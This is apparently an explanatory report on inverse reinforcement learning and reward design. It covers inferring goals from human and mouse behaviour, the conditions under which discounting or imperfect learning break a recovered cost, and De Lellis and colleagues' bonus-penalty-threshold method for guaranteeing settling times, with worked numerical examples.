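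Including movement costs and motor noise brings the estimate closer to the independent measurement, but more than half of the original excess remains. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that at the lowest contrast, where the gap was largest, people may give up tracking a target they can still see. There is no conventional test for the cost of moving, so nobody knows how far off the model's estimate of that cost is. If the model's perceptual estimate is off by a factor of two, I wouldn't put much trust in its exact figure for movement cost.

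They also analysed a second experiment, in which three people followed a target with a finger while it wandered at five different rates. They fitted the models to four of the rates and tested them on the fifth. The subjective actor again predicted best, and its estimates of perceptual uncertainty were more consistent than those of the other models. Accurate prediction at a rate not used for fitting is better evidence than a close fit, although the task was otherwise the same.

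### Mice in a labyrinth

Animals cannot follow instructions, so their goals are even less certain. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) used Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of mice exploring a dark, 127-node labyrinth for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one end point. Another ten had not been deprived of water, and their labyrinth contained no water.

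A fixed reward describes such animals poorly, because a mouse that has just drunk wants something else. Ashwood and colleagues therefore made the reward a weighted sum of a few *goal maps*. Each map assigns a reward to every node, and the weights change slowly over time. They modelled the mice's choices the way maximum-entropy methods do.

For the thirsty mice, the model recovered one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at the entrance, or home. Water mattered more at first, and home mattered more after about six seconds. For the other mice, an "explore" map, which rewards many nodes but not the entrance, replaced the water map. The model predicted a held-out fifth of the trajectories in each group much better than methods with a fixed reward did.

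The held-out runs came from the same labyrinth, though, and Ashwood and colleagues had used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar runs from each group before fitting anything. A mouse that had learned a fixed round trip to the water would produce much the same two maps. The contrast between the groups looks like better evidence for a goal, since the reward at the water node disappears when the mice aren't thirsty, but those mice also had no water to find, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of thirst from the effect of the water.

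Other researchers have explained the same mice's behaviour with goals that switch abruptly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assigns the thirsty mice two goals, labelled "thirsty" and "tired". Ke's model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) adds the assumption that animals act on their history as well as their current location. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to infer the current goal from everything the mouse has done. They report three goals (water, home and exploring) and a better average log-likelihood on held-out runs than Ke's model, −0.65 against −0.73.

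When Sheng and colleagues modelled mouse behaviour, the score improved as they allowed more goals, from −0.87 with one to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They settled on three because the gains were shrinking and because three goals matched recognisable behaviour. When they applied the method to people steering a robot arm by remote control, the score rose steadily up to six goals, the most they tried, but they reported four because further ones lasted too briefly to name. These choices are reasonable for describing behaviour, but they mean that the number of goals depends partly on which ones the researchers could name.

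The held-out scores may also overstate how well the model predicts the mouse's choices. At each step, the network's input includes the action that the mouse takes at that step. If the score uses the network's output for the same step, the input already contains the choice being predicted. Extra goals would then raise the score simply by giving the network more ways to match that choice.

Inferred rewards can also be checked against measurements inside the brain. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards for mice that roam an arena with no explicit reward, and compares them with recorded levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger that carries reward-related signals. The correlation was about 0.3, which supports the idea that the inferred reward is related to something in the animal, but the inferred reward accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine.

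### Predicting behaviour in a new task

A good fit shows that a person behaves as if minimising some cost. To show that the person is trying to minimise it, a researcher has to change the circumstances so that that cost and the competing explanations predict different behaviour. In the cursor example, if the experimenter quadruples the penalty for errors, someone who dislikes effort should cover 94 per cent of the distance instead of 80, because u = −4x/(4 + 0.25). Someone acting from habit will still cover 80 per cent, as will someone with an unsteady hand or blurred sight who was already being as accurate as possible.

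The 94 per cent is a real prediction because the researcher fixed r beforehand and has nothing left to adjust. A habit explanation can account for any single change by adding a separate habit for the new price, but it needs another habit for every further change, while the same r covers them all. The best reason for treating a cost as a goal is that it predicts behaviour in many situations from a few numbers.

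*Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* uses a cost equal to the positive work of walking plus a constant times the duration. The constant is the work a walker would do to save a unit of time. The same cost has to account for the speeds of short walks of many lengths. Because it has only one constant to set, it is much less able to fit each walk separately than a cost with five or nine weights.

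A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the cost may be wrong, but the person may also misunderstand the new task or need practice. Testing people before and after practice helps, because a habit should persist, whereas someone pursuing a goal should adapt. Schultheis and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Izawa and colleagues, which found that people in a novel environment replanned their movements as they learned how it worked. This is evidence that habit alone does not explain reaching.

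A successful prediction supports one candidate cost over another only if the two predict different behaviour. For the lane-keeping driver, the useful test is therefore in the boat, because the candidate costs predict different behaviour there but not in the car with more drag.

The map that Ashwood and colleagues recovered attaches the reward to a place in the labyrinth, so it fits a mouse that wants water and a mouse that prefers that corner equally well. Moving the water should distinguish the two. Once the mouse has had a chance to find the new source, it should change its route if it wants water and keep returning to the old spot if it prefers the corner.

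## Designing a reward that guarantees performance

A researcher studying a thirsty mouse wants to find the reward the mouse already pursues, while an engineer training a controller needs a reward for behaviour that doesn't exist yet, such as swinging a pendulum upright within ten seconds and keeping it there. De Lellis and colleagues wrote in a 2023 preprint, and again in the 2024 published version, that to their knowledge nobody had used inverse optimal control to design rewards whose optimisation guarantees a specific control performance. They specified performance as a *settling time*, by which the state must reach a goal region, and a *steady-state error*, which sets the size of that region.

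### Possible reasons for the gap

De Lellis and colleagues do not say why the gap exists, so the explanations here are this report's own. The simplest is that inverse optimal control needs good behaviour, or a good feedback law, to start from. An engineer who already has a law that settles the plant in time can install it and doesn't need a reward. A reward becomes useful when the plant changes, but then the settling time may change too. The costs that explained the lane-keeping driver's behaviour equally well gave very different predictions of the boat's rate of return.

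Many costs fit the same behaviour, and some of them, such as a reward of zero everywhere, are useless for training. To guarantee performance, a reward must make every policy that misses the specification score lower than some policy that meets it. Showing that the expert is optimal under a reward does not prove that this condition holds.

Discounting, as shown earlier, can make an unstable law optimal, so even the right cost may produce a controller that diverges. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, whose state grows by 20 per cent per step if left alone, with the cost 0.01x² + u² and a discount factor of 0.5. With the value function px² and the law u = −kx, the Bellman equation gives

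p = 0.01 + 0.72p/(1 + 0.5p),  k = 0.6p/(1 + 0.5p).

The positive solution is p = 0.034, so the optimal gain is only 0.02. The state then grows by 18 per cent per step and is more than five times its original size after ten steps. Stabilising the plant requires a gain above 0.2, which would make the total cost about three times as high.

Without discounting, the same cost leads to a gain of 0.38, and the state shrinks by 18 per cent per step. An engineer could therefore watch a good controller, recover its cost exactly, give that cost to a learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.5, and end up with a controller that makes the state diverge. In this example, any discount factor above 0.8 restores stability, but a stable controller can still be too slow to meet a deadline. Even the undiscounted controller needs 15 steps to remove 95 per cent of the error, so it would miss a ten-step deadline.

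A learning algorithm also finds only an approximately optimal policy. With a discount factor of 0.82, the optimal gain is 0.22, which stabilises the plant. A gain of 0.19 raises the cost by only 2.6 per cent, but the state then grows by 1 per cent per step.

Inverse optimal control may still be able to produce a performance guarantee. Discounting and imperfect learning are the more serious obstacles, because they remain even when the recovered cost is exactly right.

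### Costs chosen to meet a specification

If performance includes robustness, control theorists could already guarantee a chosen level of it by 1980. An LQR loop with one input stays stable when its gain falls by up to half. To keep the loop stable until the actuator delivers only a fraction m of the intended input, the designer multiplies the LQR gain by 1/(2m), which guarantees a phase margin of arccos(m). For example, doubling the gain keeps the loop stable when the actuator loses up to three quarters of its strength, and raises the guaranteed phase margin from 60 to 75.5 degrees.

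The doubled law is also optimal, for a cost with half the weight on control effort and a state weight of Q + K'RK instead of Q. For the plant dx/dt = x + u with the cost 3x² + u², doubling the gain from 3 to 6 corresponds to the cost 12x² + ½u². A designer can therefore choose the margin first and then derive the cost.

In 1987 Takao Fujii used the inverse problem to control the speed of the response. The designer chooses decay rates, then raises an overall gain until the law passes a test for optimality. For the lane-keeping car, the law is u = −s(αy + v), where α is the desired decay rate and s is the gain. Kalman's condition k₂² ≥ 2k₁ becomes s ≥ 2α, and for every such s the error decays at least as fast as e^(−αt). With α = 1 and s = 10, the slowest part of the error decays like e^(−1.13t), and the law minimises 100y² + 80v² + u².

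In their textbook, Anderson and Moore guarantee a decay rate by weighting later costs more heavily, the reverse of discounting. In discrete time, this means using a discount factor above one. The total cost is then finite only if the state shrinks faster than the weights grow. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, a factor of 1.83 guarantees that at least 95 per cent of the error is gone after ten steps. This is ordinary forward design, but optimising the resulting cost does guarantee a rate. The method would not suit most learning algorithms, because any policy that fails to shrink the state fast enough has an infinite cost.

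For nonlinear plants, *On cost design in applications of optimal control* (Jouini and Rantzer, 2021) starts from a function V that proves stability, as in inverse optimality. It then keeps V fixed, varies the weight R on control effort, and computes the matching state cost from a formula. For the plant dx/dt = −sin x + u and V = 1 − cos x, the control law is u = −sin x/(2R) and the state cost is (1 + 1/(4R)) sin²x. A designer can try many values of R without solving the HJB equation again. The paper's theorems guarantee stability and, in a version with disturbances, a limit on how much the closed loop amplifies them.

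They do not guarantee a settling time, but an engineer who knows the plant can sometimes calculate one. In this example, the state takes 3.08/(1 + 1/(2R)) time units to fall from 1 to 0.05. The engineer can choose R = 0.23 to meet a deadline of one time unit. De Lellis and colleagues cite this work as a study of cost design.

Rai, Mou and Anderson (2025), in *Performance Index Shaping for Closed-loop Optimal Control*, start from a problem that someone has already solved and add terms to its cost. They choose an extra state cost m(x) and add up m along the trajectories of the old controller, which gives a function h. If they also penalise departures from the old control law, the new value function is the old one plus h. For dx/dt = x + u with the cost 3x² + u², the old law is u = −3x and the old value function is 3x². Taking m = θx⁴ gives h = θx⁴/8 and the new law

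u = −3x − θx³/4.

The controller now responds more strongly to large errors, while its response to small ones barely changes. Rai and colleagues prove that the new loop is stable from every starting state and that bounded disturbances at the input cause only bounded deviations.

They handle other requirements, such as limits on overshoot, by adjusting θ to reduce a penalty on sample trajectories. In one simulation, the original controller for a cart with a pole let the pole lean by up to 0.23 radians. After they tuned 45 parameters on ten trajectories, the pole stayed within the desired 0.15 radians on a test run, though this took more control effort. The stability guarantee covers every starting state, but the evidence for the limit on leaning comes only from these runs.

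Two older works come closer to contradicting the claim. *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (2026) cites a 2011 article, co-written by Nishitani, on inverse optimal control "with guaranteed convergence rates". In *Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Inverse-Optimal Design*, Vu (2026) writes that Jiménez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2017) built a cost and a control law from a designer-prescribed decay fast enough to meet a chosen deadline. Vu adds that such methods need a model of the plant.

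| Design | What it guarantees | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed margins (1980) | Gain and phase margins | A linear plant |
| Inverse regulator design (1987) | Decay rates | A linear plant |
| Prescribed decay of V (2017) | A settling time | A nonlinear plant |
| Fixed V, adjustable R (2021) | Stability and limited amplification of disturbances | A nonlinear plant |
| Performance index shaping (2025) | Stability, but overshoot only on sample trajectories | A nonlinear plant |

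De Lellis and colleagues set out to guarantee a settling time without a model of the plant, and none of these designs does that, so the claim holds in this narrower form. It is wrong if it covers every kind of performance, and doubtful even for settling times when the designer has a model.

### A bonus, a penalty and a threshold

This method designs a reward without an expert's behaviour to recover one from, so it is not inverse optimal control. It starts with any bounded reward, possibly zero, and adds a bonus b at every step that ends inside the goal region and a large negative reward e whenever the agent leaves that region. These additions deliberately change the best policy, unlike potential-based shaping, which preserves it.

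The engineer chooses the goal region, a deadline N for reaching it, and a time M before which the state must not leave it again. A trajectory is *acceptable* if it meets both time limits. The aim is to choose b, e and a threshold σ so that only acceptable trajectories have a discounted return above σ. The engineer can then recognise success by checking that the return exceeds σ.

Let the original reward be at most U_out for a step that ends outside the region, and between L_in and U_in for a step that ends inside. The bonus must be at least U_out − L_in, so that the worst step inside gives at least as much reward as the best step outside. An unacceptable trajectory must then fail in one of three ways.

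- It never reaches the region. Every step pays at most U_out, so the return is at most

 U_out/(1 − γ).

- It arrives late. The return is largest if the state arrives one step after the deadline and stays. The first N steps pay at most U_out and all later ones at most U_in + b, so the return is at most

 [U_out(1 − γ^N) + (U_in + b)γ^N]/(1 − γ).

- It leaves too early. The return is largest if the state is inside at every step except step M, because discounting softens the penalty most at the latest forbidden moment. The return is then at most

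 (U_in + b)[1/(1 − γ) − γ^(M−1)] + (U_out + e)γ^(M−1).

If the engineer chooses σ, b and e so that none of these bounds exceeds σ, every trajectory with a return above σ is acceptable. The proof applies to any sequence of states, even one the plant cannot produce, so it does not use the plant's equations. De Lellis and colleagues also require b to exceed σ(1 − γ) − L_in, which ensures that a trajectory that stays inside the region throughout has a return above σ, so the threshold is not impossibly high. They show that suitable values always exist if σ is large enough.

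For example, if the original reward is zero, γ = 0.9, N = 3 and M = 5, then σ = 10, b = 1.37 and e = −4.3 satisfy all the conditions.

| Trajectory | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Inside from step 1 onwards | 13.7 | Yes |
| Inside from step 3 onwards | 11.1 | Yes |
| Inside from step 4 onwards | 9.99 | No |
| Inside from step 1 onwards, except at step 5 | 9.98 | No |
| Inside at steps 3, 4 and 5 only | 0.5 | Yes |
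| Never inside | 0 | No |

A return above σ proves success, but a successful trajectory can also have a return below σ. The trajectory in the second-to-last row meets both time limits, but its return is low because it leaves as soon as the rules allow.

Any policy whose return from the given starting state is above σ is acceptable. If such a policy exists, the optimal policy is also acceptable, because its return is at least as high. The method therefore allows for imperfect learning, unlike a reward that guarantees only that its exact optimum is acceptable.

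### The pendulum and the lunar lander

De Lellis and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulations. In one, a motor has to swing a pendulum from hanging straight down to upright. The goal region contains all states whose distance from upright and at rest, combining angle and speed, is within 0.42. The pendulum had to enter this region within 500 steps and not leave before step 1,001. The standard reward for this simulation lies between about −16.3 and 0 per step, and they used a discount factor of 0.99.

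With the chosen threshold of 10,000, the bonus is about 15,200 and the penalty is about −3.5 × 10¹⁰. The penalty is so large because it must still matter if the pendulum leaves at step 1,000, when discounting has shrunk it by a factor of about 23,000.

De Lellis and colleagues trained a controller five times with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each state and action. All five controllers met the requirements. However, the returns during training got worse as the controller improved, because it reached the goal region more often and the algorithm's random exploratory actions then pushed it out again, which triggered the penalty. They suggest pausing training from time to time to test the policy without random actions.

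In the other simulation, a spacecraft with three thrusters had to land gently on a pad, again within 500 steps. The threshold was 12,000, the bonus about 3,040 and the penalty about −6.9 × 10⁹. A neural network learned the values this time, and all five trained policies landed successfully. During training, the simulation stopped after a correct landing, so the spacecraft could never leave the pad and incur the penalty. The experiment therefore does not test whether a neural network can learn when its data include such an extreme penalty.

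Neither experiment includes a controller trained on the original reward alone, so the results show that learning can succeed with the added terms, but not how often it would have failed without them.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes a deterministic plant. If chance affects the outcome, the learner maximises the average return, and an average above σ doesn't show that each trajectory is acceptable. In the small example, suppose that a policy reaches the region at step 1 and stays there in 80 per cent of runs, but never arrives in the rest. Its average return is 0.8 × 13.7 = 10.96, which is above the threshold even though one run in five fails. De Lellis and colleagues leave random plants for future work.

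The theorem also assumes that some policy achieves a return above σ. The engineer can always write down a sequence of states with a return that high, but the plant may be unable to follow it. De Lellis and colleagues offer a partial check. If the state can move at most a distance H per step and starts further than NH from the goal region, no policy can meet the deadline. Passing this check does not show that the task is possible, and a general test would require knowledge of the plant that the method is meant to do without.

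Learning can be slow because the added reward is sparse. The agent receives no bonus until it reaches the goal region, which may take a very long time if the region is distant or small. Choosing the smallest permitted bonus and penalty helps, but the penalty must still grow like 1/γ^(M−1) as the required stay gets longer.

To judge a policy without running it, the engineer has to rely on the algorithm's estimate of its return. This works if the estimate's error is smaller than the distance between the true return and σ. Q-learning meets this condition eventually, but algorithms that use neural networks have no such guarantee in general and tend to overestimate values. An engineer who distrusts the estimate can simulate the policy and add up the rewards, but the simulation also shows directly whether the state arrived on time and stayed. The threshold therefore adds little as a test, and is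 useful mainly because it makes the best policy acceptable.

### Deadlines in newer work

Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, also design rewards for tasks with a deadline. Their agents must reach a target set in time, avoid forbidden states, and use as little fuel (or time) as possible. An agent gains α for reaching the target, and loses λ for entering a forbidden state and |μ| for each unit of fuel it uses. Each attempt ends when the agent reaches the target, enters a forbidden state or runs out of time, and rewards are not discounted.

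They prove that the best policy for this reward solves the original problem if the plant has no noise, λ is greater than α, and |μ| is less than α/τ, where τ is the most fuel that a policy meeting all the constraints needs from any permitted start. Under such a policy, a successful journey earns at least α − |μ|τ, which is positive, while a failed one earns at most zero. Among successful journeys, the one that uses the least fuel earns the most. If α = 10 and τ = 4, the penalty per unit of fuel must stay below 2.5. With a penalty of 3, a journey that uses 4 units of fuel would earn −2, and the agent would do better to stay put.

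Ni and colleagues first train the agents on simpler versions of the task, which lets them estimate τ and also helps with the sparse reward. Their guarantee covers reaching the goal but not staying there, because each attempt ends on arrival. The guarantee does not use inverse optimal control.

The most direct challenge to the claim came in October 2026. Vu (2026), in *Predefined-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Inverse-Optimal Design*, uses inverse optimality to build a cost that meets a deadline set by the designer, even though part of the plant is unknown. The November paper on fixed-time learning gives a simpler version, in which the deadline follows from the designer's choice of decay. The designer picks a function V and requires it to fall at the rate

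dV/dt = −c₁V^a − c₂V^b, with a < 1 < b.

If V starts above 1, the second term alone brings it down to 1 within 1/(c₂(b − 1)) time units, however large it was. The first term then brings it from 1 to exactly zero within a further 1/(c₁(1 − a)). With a = 3/4, b = 3/2 and c₁ = c₂ = 4, the state therefore reaches its target within 1.5 time units from any starting point. A linear law only approaches the target, and it takes longer to get within a given distance when the state starts further away.

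Vu then finds the control law that produces this decay with the least effort and constructs a cost for which it is optimal. For the plant dx/dt = x + u with V = x², the law is

u = −x − 2 sign(x)√|x| − 2x|x|.

At x = 10 the input is −216, compared with −30 for the law u = −3x. Meeting a deadline from every starting state requires very large inputs far from the target.

The cost contains a term that multiplies the input by the state. With such terms every stabilising law is optimal for some cost, so optimality adds no guarantee of its own. The deadline comes from the prescribed decay of V, and the cost gives the learning algorithm something to optimise.

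This work weakens the claim but does not fully overturn it. Vu first fits a neural network to the unknown part of the plant, so the method still relies on a learned model. It also assumes that the designer knows how the inputs enter the plant and that the state stays within a bounded region. Because the model is imperfect, the state reaches only a small neighbourhood of the target. The November bound also leaves out the time spent collecting data to identify the plant.

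The input must also be able to change V at every state other than the target. The lane-keeping car violates this condition for every smooth V. For any small distance y from the lane centre, V is lowest at some sideways speed v, and steering has no immediate effect on V there. The same problem affects any plant with a constant input matrix and fewer independent inputs than states, which includes most mechanical systems.

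### When a learned reward is safe to optimise

An engineer may still prefer to learn a reward from an expert, because nobody can easily write down a goal region for good driving. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) measure how well a candidate reward r fits the expert by subtracting the expert's return under r from the best return that any policy can achieve under r. The expert is optimal under r if the difference is zero, and nearly optimal if it is small.

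We can infer little from this measure about what happens when a learner optimises r, as a version of their example shows. In it, an expert who can choose a muffin, a cake or a bad soup always eats the muffin.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall of the expert | Choice that maximises the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | Muffin |
| Candidate A | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | Cake |
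| Candidate B | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | Soup |

Both candidates fit the expert's behaviour equally well. Optimising candidate A loses 0.01 of true reward, but optimising candidate B loses 2. The expert never touches the cake or the soup, so no number of demonstrations can show which candidate is safer.

Lazzati and colleagues also show that finding every reward that fits can require a number of demonstrations that grows with the number of states. They therefore test one candidate reward at a time. For a class of problems with a linear structure, the data needed for this test does not depend on the number of states. This makes it practical to reject rewards that don't fit the expert's behaviour, but candidate B would pass whenever candidate A does.

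A reward that is safe to optimise has to rank policies that the expert never demonstrated. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a *task-aligned* reward as one that ranks acceptable policies above unacceptable ones. Any policy that scores highly enough under such a reward is acceptable, even if it differs from the expert's. Designing this reward requires knowing which policies are acceptable, which cannot be determined from the demonstrations alone.

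The reward of De Lellis and colleagues satisfies a weaker condition. In the small example, an acceptable trajectory earned 0.5 while an unacceptable one earned 9.99, so the ranking can be wrong below the threshold σ. The ranking is correct above σ, which is enough for optimisation. A learner whose return is within ε of the best will still produce an acceptable trajectory as long as the best return is above σ + ε.

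Because the original reward can be any bounded function, an engineer could combine the two approaches by adding the bonus and the penalty to a reward learned from an expert. The learned reward would guide the agent before it first reaches the goal region. The threshold would hold even if that reward were as misleading as candidate B, but a misleading reward could still keep the agent from ever finding the region.
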